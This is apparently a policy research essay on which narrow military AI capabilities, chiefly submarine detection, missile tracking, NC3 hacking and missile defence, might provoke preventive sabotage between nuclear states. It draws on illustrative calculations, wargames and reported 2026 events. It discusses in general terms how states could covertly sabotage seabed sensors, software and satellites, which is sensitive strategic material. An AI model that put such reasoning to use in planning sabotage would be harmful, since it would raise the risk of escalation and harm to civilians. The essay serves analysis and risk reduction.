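China's planned undersea network, for example, is visible to outsiders in outline. The US Navy's director of intelligence, Brookes (2026), has publicly described its sonar arrays, floating platforms, satellite-linked buoys and drones. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) inferred from the role of a university and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that the network was still in research and prototyping. He looked 10 to 15 years ahead for its effects, and called his conclusions tentative because little information is public. American planners therefore have years of warning that the network is coming, but they may not know its range for detecting submarines.

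A large sensor network is hard to hide. Watching a patrol area of 3 million square kilometres would take about 9,500 floating sensors with a 10 km range. Even if a rival had only a one in a thousand chance of noticing each sensor, it would almost certainly notice at least one. With a line of 50 sensors across a strait, its chance of noticing any would be about 5 percent. A small network at a chokepoint could therefore stay secret, and a rival that found one of the sensors might not guess what it was for.

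Software is much harder to see than hardware. If Sanchez is right that only AI processing of passive sonar can improve detection, the most realistic threat to submarines comes from software, which satellites can't photograph. A navy can install a better algorithm on hydrophones that have been on the seabed for years, which would shorten searches without changing how the cables and ships look.

A rival might notice the software being used to hunt submarines. In the earlier example, ten attack submarines (SSNs) needed months to search for five missile submarines (SSBNs), and a rival can count the SSNs missing from port. An unusual number at sea would be a warning, though an ambiguous one. A strike on mobile launchers might give less warning because the missiles that would carry it out are already on alert.

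The victim of a secret intrusion into NC3 may learn of it only when something stops working. But the hacker first has to explore the network, and the victim may notice that. In *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a collection of Russian and Chinese views, the Chinese contributors warn that a state that detects such probing may become more likely to escalate in a crisis.

### What sabotage would delay

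Sabotage delays a system only if repairing the damage takes longer than finishing the rest of the system. If the sensors take ten years to build and the software takes three, destroying every copy of the software in year five causes no delay, because engineers can replace it by year eight. Destroying it in year ten would delay the system by three years, but by then the owner would almost certainly have backups. Secretly making the software unreliable could do more lasting damage than deleting it.

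A saboteur who secretly corrupts an opponent's classifier may ensure that a disarming strike would fail, but the opponent's leaders would still trust the classifier and might order the strike anyway. To deter them, the saboteur has to make them doubt the system, and then they will test and repair it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* places quieter attacks below physical strikes on its ladder of escalation. These attacks would mostly affect a counterforce system's software, which is the part its owner can restore fastest. Destroyed sensors usually take longer to replace, but destroying them is more likely to start a conflict.

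Seabed equipment is a partial exception because damage to it can look like an accident. Senator Jim Risch counted at least eight acts of undersea sabotage in the Baltic since 2022 and thought Russia was probably responsible (Mackie, 2026, *U.S. Must Improve Response to Subsea Cable Sabotage, Lawmakers Warn*). None led to open fighting between Russia and NATO, but they helped bring about a NATO operation, Baltic Sentry, which Truman Project's *The Silent War Beneath the Arctic Seas* describes as a combination of seabed sensors, undersea drones and naval patrols. A state that damaged cables to protect its submarines could end up exposing them to more sensors.

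The threatened state can also weaken some parts of the system without attacking, by changing the machinery of its SSBNs or repairing flaws in its own command network.

### The observability objection

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, requires each state to judge how close its rival is to success. The AI Frontiers commentary gives several reasons to doubt that states can do this. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but those counts miss better algorithms and ways of learning from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had taken far less money and hardware than its American equivalents. Progress may also be too fast for spies to follow, or spread across too many laboratories. Spying itself raises tensions, because an agent who can monitor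 a rival's research may also be able to steal it.

The commentary is about superintelligence, but much of it applies even more strongly to a sonar classifier. A small neural network can classify sonar signals, so a navy could train one without an enormous data centre or a chip purchase that would reveal the project. The sensors and ships around it are easier to observe than an AI laboratory's ideas, but they may have been in service for years, so seeing them might not reveal the new classifier.

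Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of the race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage could even improve visibility, because a state that fears an attack has a reason to prove that its project is harmless. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems could inspect a project's code on site and report only whether the project broke the agreed rules.

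The reply is a fair defence of MAIM against the charge that it creates the problem. It doesn't show that the threat would work, since a state that discovers a finished system is too late to prevent it. Inspections would also be harder to arrange at a naval sonar laboratory than at a commercial data centre. To judge a classifier, an inspector has to know what it can detect, and a rival that learned this could hide its submarines better. An AI inspector that answered only yes or no would reduce the problem if both navies trusted it, though neither could be sure that the other had given it the best version of the software.

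### Attacking too soon or noticing too late

A state with poor information may attack a project that would have failed anyway (a false positive) or overlook one that succeeds (a false negative). Unless its intelligence improves, it can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other.

Imagine 100 suspicious projects, of which ten would produce a working counterforce system. The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the choice of standard matters:

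| Evidence required for a warning | Working systems detected | Working systems missed | Harmless projects flagged | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 18 | 31% |
| Weak | 9 | 1 | 36 | 20% |

In the earlier illustrative calculation, sabotage was better than adapting only if the rival's project had more than a 46 percent chance of working. Of the three standards, only strong evidence meets that test. A government that waited for strong evidence would attack few harmless projects but miss half the dangerous ones. A major advantage of adapting is that decoys and quieter submarines give some protection even against systems nobody has discovered, while a saboteur has to know what to attack.

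A second, independent warning at the moderate standard would raise the estimated chance that the project works from 31 to 64 percent, enough to make sabotage the better choice in the example. But if two agencies rely on the same informer, their warnings count as only one, and a government may not realise this until later.

Worst-case planning changes the result even without new evidence. Planners responsible for a nuclear deterrent have good reason to be pessimistic, because underestimating a threat could lead to their country's destruction. If they assume that 50 of the 100 projects are dangerous, a single moderate warning implies an 80 percent chance that the project works, and sabotage looks justified. However, planners can be just as pessimistic about escalation, so their decision may depend on which disaster they find easier to imagine. If they put the risk of escalation at 10 percent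 instead of 5, sabotage is worthwhile only if the project is at least 96 percent likely to work.

If a project needs ten years of visible construction, a rival government can watch it for several years and still have time to act. If the project is only software, the government may suspect nothing until it works, when it is too late for a preventive attack. A government is probably most tempted to attack on weak evidence between these cases, when it sees enough to be frightened but can't judge what the system can do. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar result for weapons programmes in general.

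A state can also deliberately mislead its rival. The AI Frontiers commentary predicts that states will spread false information understating their progress to avoid sabotage. China's state media have done the opposite, claiming that the country's sensor network will leave submarines nowhere to hide. This claim may keep some foreign submarines away, but it also makes an unfinished network look operational.

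### Sensors with more than one use

Most sensors that might expose an SSBN also have uses that are easier to defend in public. Marine Technology Magazine (2023) describes a technique that turns unused fibres in ordinary undersea cables into sensor arrays equivalent to thousands of hydrophones. The world has about 1.2 million km of such cable. But detecting a submarine is much harder than detecting sound in general. A blue whale's moan, an example the magazine mentions, can exceed 180 decibels, while open sources put Russian nuclear submarines at about 110, a difference of ten million times in power.

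Scientific and commercial research also makes a military capability harder to recognise. *Fluid Foundations*, a study of submarine detection, finds that civilian concerns such as climate change increasingly drive progress in ocean sensing. Brookes raises the same issue about deep-sea mining, where Chinese state companies hold five of the 22 permits that the International Seabed Authority has issued for exploring certain mineral deposits. Their surveys can map the seabed and measure how sound travels, which would help a navy place sensors, improve its sonar or hide its own submarines.

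The purpose of a military sensor can be just as hard to judge. Britain's Atlantic Net and China's network both have defensive uses, but a hydrophone that can detect an SSN can also detect an equally loud SSBN. In *Entanglement*, the Chinese contributors make this point about American underwater drones. Even if the United States wanted to threaten only China's attack submarines, China might suspect that its SSBNs were the real target.

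The sensors' location is often the best clue to their purpose. A line of sensors between Greenland and Scotland poses little threat to Russian SSBNs, which seldom cross it. Sensors outside an SSBN base would be much harder to explain as cable protection.

A rival would find it even harder to tell what a radar satellite is for, because the same satellite can image a flood for an insurer and a missile base for an intelligence agency. Navies also buy data and equipment commercially. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that the US Navy buy commercial sensors to supplement the satellite images and other public data it already uses. Attacking a commercial satellite would harm customers in countries outside the dispute, and their governments might side with the satellite's owner.

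Dual use makes a rival more likely both to raise a false alarm and to miss a real threat. The rival can mistake a harmless cable project for preparation for a disarming strike, or believe a government that is preparing one when it says its sensors are there to protect cables.

### Could an attack on sensors look like the start of a nuclear war?

Sensors that search for submarines or mobile launchers help an attacker choose its targets. Early-warning radars and satellites detect incoming missiles. Attacking these warning systems is much more alarming than attacking the search sensors, because a state about to launch a nuclear strike would want to disable its victim's warning systems first.

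An attack meant for one kind of sensor can damage another, or cut commanders' communications. CSBA's *Undersea Cables and the Future of Submarine Competition* points out that classified military messages travel through the same undersea cables as civilian traffic. A saboteur who cut a cable to disable its acoustic sensors might also interrupt military communications.

A state may also attack early-warning systems for purely conventional reasons. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls these "incidental attacks" and expects new weapons to make them more tempting. For example, early-warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of a long-range hypersonic glider. If the United States deployed such gliders with conventional warheads, it would have a new reason to attack Russian or Chinese warning satellites in a conventional war. Some Chinese experts have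 proposed destroying American warning satellites, also for conventional reasons.

Sabotage that is tolerable in peacetime could be extremely dangerous in a crisis, because how the victim interprets the loss depends heavily on the timing. Suppose that during a severe crisis a government sees a 1 percent chance that its rival is about to launch a disarming strike. Such a strike would have a 90 percent chance of disabling a certain warning radar. If no strike is coming, there is a 5 percent chance that a conventional attack or an accident will disable it. If the radar fails, the government should raise its estimate of the chance of a disarming strike to about 15 percent. If its starting estimate were 1 in 10,000, as it might be in peacetime, the same failure would raise it only to about 0.2 percent.

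Losing ground radars as well as early-warning satellites would be worse than losing the satellites alone. Russian contributors write in *Entanglement* that Moscow might begin the launch sequence for its land-based missiles if it lost its early-warning satellites. Under standard procedures, it would probably wait for ground radars to confirm an attack before firing, but it could also treat the destruction of those radars as confirmation. An attacker who disabled both kinds of sensor for conventional military reasons could therefore remove a safeguard against accidental war.

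Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian warning radars in May 2024 were a real-world test of such fears. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, Acton (2024) judged the military benefit small. The radar at Armavir covered only a slice of the war zone, and the one at Orsk was too far away to help Russian operations. He worried that Russia might think Washington had ordered the attacks to prepare for a nuclear war. A Russian deputy foreign minister warned of an "asymmetrical" response, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

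Iran did similar damage to American systems in 2026. An analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that Iranian strikes had hit at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American military sites, including radars and communications equipment. The Aviationist (2026) reported that Iran damaged an American-made early-warning radar in Qatar, and The Space Review reported that it destroyed satellite terminals at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. The first Trump administration had said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on its warning systems, but the United States did not do so in this case.

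These cases show that losing a warning radar doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. They are much less reassuring about attacks by one nuclear state on another, because neither Ukraine nor Iran had nuclear weapons to use in a follow-up strike. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a similar distinction about Ukraine's later raid on Russian bombers, noting that Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States.

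China might destroy the satellites that track its mobile launchers simply to protect the launchers. But it would probably want to move them before the United States could restore coverage. American commanders would then see a sudden loss of satellites followed by signs that Chinese missiles were leaving their bases. A Chinese attack could begin the same way, so the commanders might not be able to tell what China intended.

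The most extreme option would be a nuclear explosion in orbit, whose radiation could damage many satellites at once, including those of neutral countries and the attacker. The Irish Times' *‘Pearl Harbor in space’* (2026) covers German reports, based on leaked intelligence, that Russia plans to launch a nuclear warhead into space. The United States has no tested response to a nuclear detonation there, according to a war-game report described in Livingstone's *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (2026). An American president might have to improvise a response while unsure which warning satellites still worked.

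Governments can reduce some of these risks on their own. Acton's simplest proposal is to teach military planners that an attack on a warning sensor may have a conventional purpose, and that the other side may think their own attacks have a nuclear one. He also suggests an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude. This would help protect the most important warning and communication satellites, which operate in high orbits. It would do little to protect radar satellites, which fly much lower, so a state could still prepare to attack the satellites that track its launchers.

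## Which narrow AI capability is most likely to provoke preventive action?

Submarine detection is the most likely of the three counterforce uses of AI to provoke peacetime sabotage, because its sensors lie on the open seabed and damage to them can look accidental. Tracking mobile missiles is more dangerous once a crisis has begun. Breaking into a rival's nuclear command network (NC3) could do the most harm but gives the victim the least reason to attack, since a victim that discovers the break-in can repair its own system. All three are unlikely to lead to an open attack on a nuclear-armed rival.

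### Submarines, launchers and command networks

This table rates how strongly each capability meets the five conditions that favour preventive action. The ratings are judgements about a typical nuclear state. Submarine detection would rate higher for Britain, because it has only one submarine on patrol.

| Condition | Submarine detection | Mobile-missile tracking | NC3 penetration |
|---|---|---|---|
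| Large, sudden shift in power | Medium: serious, but sonar improves gradually | Medium: grave for small forces, but satellites take years to build | Strong: one flaw could silence many weapons at once, if only for a time |
| Visible project | Medium: rivals can see the sensors but not the software | Strong: rivals can count satellites and follow their orbits | Weak: the intruder hides |
| Reachable target | Strong: seabed cables are hard to guard | Medium: a few large satellites are vulnerable, thousands of small ones much less so | Weak: hacking tools are easy to copy |
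| Poor alternatives | Medium: decoys and bastions help, but new submarines take a decade or more | Medium: decoys are cheap, but small countries have few places to hide | Weak: the victim can repair its own network |
| Tolerable risk of escalation | Medium: a cut cable may look accidental, though less so in a crisis | Weak: destroying satellites may look like the start of a war | Medium: repairs provoke nobody, but hacking the hackers might |

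One weak condition can rule out an attack, so adding up the ratings would be a mistake. For example, a government that doesn't know about an intrusion into its NC3 has no reason to act against it.

The earlier comparison of waiting, adapting and sabotage shows how much depends on the alternatives. If sabotage removes more of the danger than adapting does, it is the better choice when

q > (C + rW − A) / ((s − a)L)

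The symbols are the same as before: q is the chance that the project works, A and C are the prices of adapting and sabotage, a and s are the shares of the danger they remove, and r is the risk of escalation. L and W, the losses from a working project and from war, are again 1,000, while A is 5 and C is 1. The other numbers are also invented:

- Seabed sensors: sabotage removes 60 percent of the danger with a 3 percent risk of escalation, and adapting removes 40 percent. Sabotage is better once the project is 13 percent likely to work.
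- Radar satellites: as in the earlier example with a 10 percent risk of escalation, the project must be 96 percent likely to work.
- NC3 penetration: repairs remove 80 percent, and an attack on the hackers removes only 30 percent. Sabotage is never better.

The low threshold for seabed sensors depends on the saboteur's belief that it can avoid escalation. At a 10 percent risk of escalation, the threshold rises from 13 to 48 percent.

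In a crisis, the ranking of these capabilities changes. Horowitz warns that a state unsure of its submarines or launchers may feel pressure to strike first, although he doubts that tracking alone would disarm any state.

### Missile defence

Missile defence reduces the number of submarines and launchers that an attacker has to find. AI could help it distinguish warheads from the objects around them. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a North Korean warhead aimed at the continental United States would coast through space for about 20 to 30 minutes, along with discarded rocket parts and possibly decoys. Sorting these objects is a narrow task, but the rest of the system consists of rockets, radars and satellites, so missile defence is only partly an AI capability.

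The physicists asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten fired in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. They excluded multiple warheads, manoeuvring warheads and the larger Russian and Chinese forces. Even against this limited threat, they judged American capabilities to be low and likely to stay low for the whole period. The United States had spent about $400 billion over more than 65 years without showing that any system worked against a realistic attack. The assessment revises a 2022 study, and its forecast is probably more reliable for the rockets than for the software, which has improved greatly since.

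President Trump's Golden Dome programme is much more ambitious. His executive order of January 2025 called for a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. In September 2026 the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, described a more modest plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to defend against smaller states and against surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons. Companies competing to build space-based interceptors are due to begin flight tests in 2027. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would fully carry out the order.

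Better software would matter much more against a small arsenal than a large one. Suppose AI raised each interceptor's chance of a hit from 55 to 80 percent. With four interceptors for each of ten North Korean warheads, the chance of stopping all ten would rise from about two-thirds to 98 percent, though it would be lower if one decoy could fool all four interceptors. If 60 Chinese warheads survived a first strike, about 25 would get past the 44 existing interceptors, compared with 36 at the lower hit rate, which would still be a catastrophe.

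A weak defence can still be provocative. The American Physical Society points out that missile defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately. Two leaders of that study, Lamb and Grego (2026), argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that rivals will respond to what the system might become. In 2018 President Putin announced new nuclear delivery systems and presented them as a response to America's withdrawal, 16 years earlier, from the treaty limiting missile defences. Lamb and Grego expect rivals to add warheads, build weapons that fly around the defence, and prepare to hack it or attack it with anti-satellite weapons. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) also warns of an arms race, as does the Russian government, according to *Cúpula Dourada dos EUA ameaça a estabilidade global* (2026) from the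 Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil.

These are good reasons to expect a build-up, but weaker reasons to expect a preventive attack. Interceptors in orbit would be easy to see and fairly easy to reach. But if the United States needs more than 1,600 of them to stop a single North Korean missile, a rival loses little by waiting while the first few hundred are launched. It can build anti-satellite weapons in the meantime and decide later whether to use them, much as Soviet planners did in the 1980s.

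Current long-range missiles burn their engines for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor meant to hit them during that time has to fire almost at once. Lamb and Grego think such a defence would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. The executive order behind Golden Dome also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch, which requires finding them. Russia and China therefore have reason to see Golden Dome and launcher tracking as parts of the same threat.

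### Hacking and codebreaking

The AI systems that hack best are general-purpose models, so broad offensive hacking is not really a narrow capability. Governments and companies issued several warnings about it in 2026, and nearly all recommended better defences. In June, Western intelligence agencies warned in a joint statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They told company boards to make sure their protection would work in a real incident. In August, more than 100 companies called for collective action to secure critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

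China also responded with restraint when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that China was highly likely to make frequent use of AI for hacking by 2028. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the claim a smear and proposed new international rules under the United Nations. Public statements can conceal other plans, but the absence of threats is consistent with the incentives, since states hack one another all the time, hacking software is easy to copy, and every major power wants the same tools.

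Codebreaking could threaten nuclear forces more directly, since decoded messages might reveal where launchers and submarines are. Recent progress here also came from general-purpose models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

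Later discoveries caused much more alarm. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It said that AI laboratories had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use (Tangermann 2026, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) reports that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, so Tangermann's headline overstates what they had done.

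The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work done by a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the results. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were making it harder for their models to help develop new attacks. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA then disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

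If the NSA did make the request, it was trying to slow American laboratories to keep their discoveries from a rival. That suggests real alarm about codebreaking, but slowing domestic research is very different from attacking a Chinese laboratory. Sabotage would also achieve little. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so another laboratory could find them.

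Changing the encryption removes more of the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. Nuclear forces will probably take longer, and new encryption can't protect messages a rival has already recorded. The new methods also need checking, because Chinese AI models helped researchers in Finland and China find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to withstand future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026).

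### Biological and autonomous weapons

AI for designing biological weapons could be a narrow tool, such as a program that only designs proteins, or a general model that helps with every stage of the work. It might threaten huge numbers of people, but it would not stop a nuclear state from retaliating. A laboratory is also small and easy to hide, and its owner may not be a government.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a set of RAND exercises, provides the best recent evidence on how officials might respond. Players simulated a meeting of the US National Security Council during a biological crisis that AI had helped to cause. They concluded that containing the capability was probably infeasible and consistently gave priority to resilience, including medical countermeasures and better detection, according to ThinkTankWeekly's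 summary of the same title (2026). The exercises also produced proposals for more counterintelligence and for monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, which could help a government find a laboratory to attack. Such an attack is much easier to imagine if the laboratory is in a country without nuclear weapons.

Autonomous conventional weapons mostly use narrow AI, and they could threaten a nuclear state by defeating its army very quickly. Horowitz writes that leaders who fear such a defeat might adopt launch on warning or delegate the authority to fire, but he notes that nuclear war plans already account for conventional defeat. Drones and their software accumulate gradually across many factories and units, so a single act of sabotage would seldom change much. Autonomy could also strengthen a weak deterrent, since an uncrewed nuclear-armed submarine might stay at sea for years. Russia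 has described a weapon of this kind, Poseidon, though outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment.

### Automated AI research

AI that does AI research is the strongest rival to counterforce AI as a trigger for preventive action, but it is not narrow. One such system could help produce better sonar software, cheaper interceptors and new ways to hack. Pimpale argues that a state losing its deterrent would want to attack this root cause. It might disrupt the leading AI state's supply chain, corrupt its training data or sabotage its training runs. He thinks that direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start wars, and that all these measures work only if they come early. Once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable AI, slowing the next one may not help.

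Data centres make better targets than copies of a sonar classifier. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would push a project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars and make later expansion extremely difficult. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that threats of sabotage work only if rivals can detect and respond in less than a country's breakout time, the time it needs to advance secretly past an agreed limit.

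*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". A government that believed this about its rival would have a strong motive for preventive action. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the United States prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary threatening attacks, possibly nuclear ones, if it thinks an American project is close to a decisive advantage. This recommendation is not evidence that any government has a policy of making such threats.

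There are good reasons to doubt that the winner would gain so much. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise predicts that early superintelligence will struggle against nuclear deterrence. It adds that China will probably have time to notice and respond if AI takes months or years to reach that level.

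### What wargames can tell us

No published survey seems to have asked officials or experts which AI capability would justify an attack. The closest evidence comes from exercises about general AI. Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team ran 52 two-hour exercises over about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 players per exercise and six runs per scenario. Even if six runs of a scenario produced no preventive attack, the true rate of attack in that scenario could still be nearly 40 percent. Girven says the exercises are meant to help governments prepare, not to predict what they will do.

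RAND's design may also affect what players choose. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, players face a crisis on the path to advanced AI while someone playing the National Security Advisor guides the discussion. The format is useful for studying American preparedness but less informative about what Chinese or Russian leaders would do.

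Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes another exercise, in which teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. Governments that thought they were falling behind did sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying extremely powerful AI. This shows that players find such an attack plausible, but they don't risk losing a city, as a real government might. The game also concerns general AI, so the result supports automated AI research as a trigger but provides little evidence about sonar or satellites.

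A mathematical model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives similar support. It treats the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. If they play only once, mutual sabotage is an equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing its choice alone. The prospect of "wonder weapons" makes the game less stable, while adding shared dangers to the model, such as AI that escapes control, can create conditions for cooperation. Real governments also expect to deal with each other again, which gives them another reason for restraint.

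Uncertainty may be more dangerous than a clear lead. In her paper for Perry World House's expert collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. A submarine-detection system could create the same danger if nobody outside the project knew its range.

### Does counterforce AI rank first?

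This ranking compares how likely each AI capability is to provoke preventive action in peacetime, including covert sabotage. It excludes wartime attacks and attacks on states without nuclear weapons.

| Capability | Is it narrow? | Likeliest response | Chance of preventive action, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | No | Spying, then perhaps covert sabotage | Highest |
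| Submarine detection | Yes | Decoys and better bastions, perhaps with damage to sensors | Highest of the narrow capabilities |
| Mobile-missile tracking | Yes | Decoys, more launchers and anti-satellite weapons | Moderate, but rises sharply in a crisis |
| Missile defence | Partly | More warheads and anti-satellite weapons | Moderate |
| NC3 penetration | Partly, since general models can do the hacking | Repairs | Low |
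| Codebreaking | Not in recent practice | New encryption | Low |
| Broad hacking | No | Stronger defences | Low |
| Autonomous conventional weapons | Mostly | Similar weapons | Low |
| Biological weapons design | Sometimes | Detection and medical countermeasures | Low |

The best argument for ranking counterforce AI first is that a secure deterrent makes the other threats bearable. A state that can always retaliate can live with a rival's better hackers, faster drones and richer economy, because the rival can't safely use them to conquer it. Without the deterrent, those advantages become much more frightening. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

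The best argument against expecting a preventive attack on counterforce AI is that it makes a poor target. Its software is easy to copy, its effects are usually partial, and the threatened state can often protect itself more easily by adapting its forces. A government prepared to risk war would do better to attack the research that might produce many such systems, especially if it expected its rival's lead to grow. Fear of narrow AI might therefore lead it to attack a general AI project.

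That argument is convincing where a government believes that one AI project could produce a decisive lead, which is why automated AI research comes first in the table. But if Fearon is right and nuclear forces could survive even superintelligence, losing the AI race would be bearable, and governments would have less reason to attack data centres. Among the narrow capabilities, submarine detection is clearly the most likely target for quiet sabotage. Rivals complain more loudly about missile defence, but they can answer it with more warheads.

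### Four pairs of states

Peacetime sabotage is most likely between the United States and China. China could damage some of the American and Japanese sensors that its noisy SSBNs have to pass, and blame a fishing boat. It also has good alternatives to sabotage, since it can keep its submarines in defended waters and go on adding warheads. The United States has less reason to fear for its own SSBNs, but it might sabotage China's undersea network to protect American attack submarines. China could easily mistake that for a threat to its deterrent, because the same network helps guard Chinese SSBNs.

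Missile defence is the main irritant between the United States and Russia. Russia has too many mobile launchers and submarines for a partial improvement in tracking to disarm it, and the end of New START has made it easier for Russia to adapt. Lamb and Grego point out that Russia could rapidly put more warheads on its existing missiles. That would be cheaper and safer than attacking American satellites in peacetime. If the United States began to deploy thousands of interceptors in orbit, Russia would have a stronger reason to threaten them.

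**India and Pakistan.** Pakistan has no working missile submarines, so it has most reason to fear launcher tracking. India could combine its own satellite images with commercial ones, so Pakistan would have no single decisive project to sabotage. If India improved its tracking of Chinese launchers, it could also use the software against Pakistan. Preemption in a crisis is a greater danger than preventive attack. Pakistan would then have to decide whether to disperse its launchers, and each side would fear acting too late.

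**United States and North Korea.** North Korea is the most exposed of the threatened states, because its territory is small and even a limited missile defence might stop the missiles that survived an attack. It has little ability to destroy American satellites or undersea sensors, so more missiles, better decoys and delegated launch authority are much more realistic responses. The American Physical Society reports that experts regard deterring forcible regime change as a primary purpose of North Korea's weapons, so its leaders would have a great deal to lose. The Society also notes that some people may value a limited missile defence because it could make a preventive war easier for the United States to start. The United States, which would own the AI, may be more tempted to attack than North Korea.
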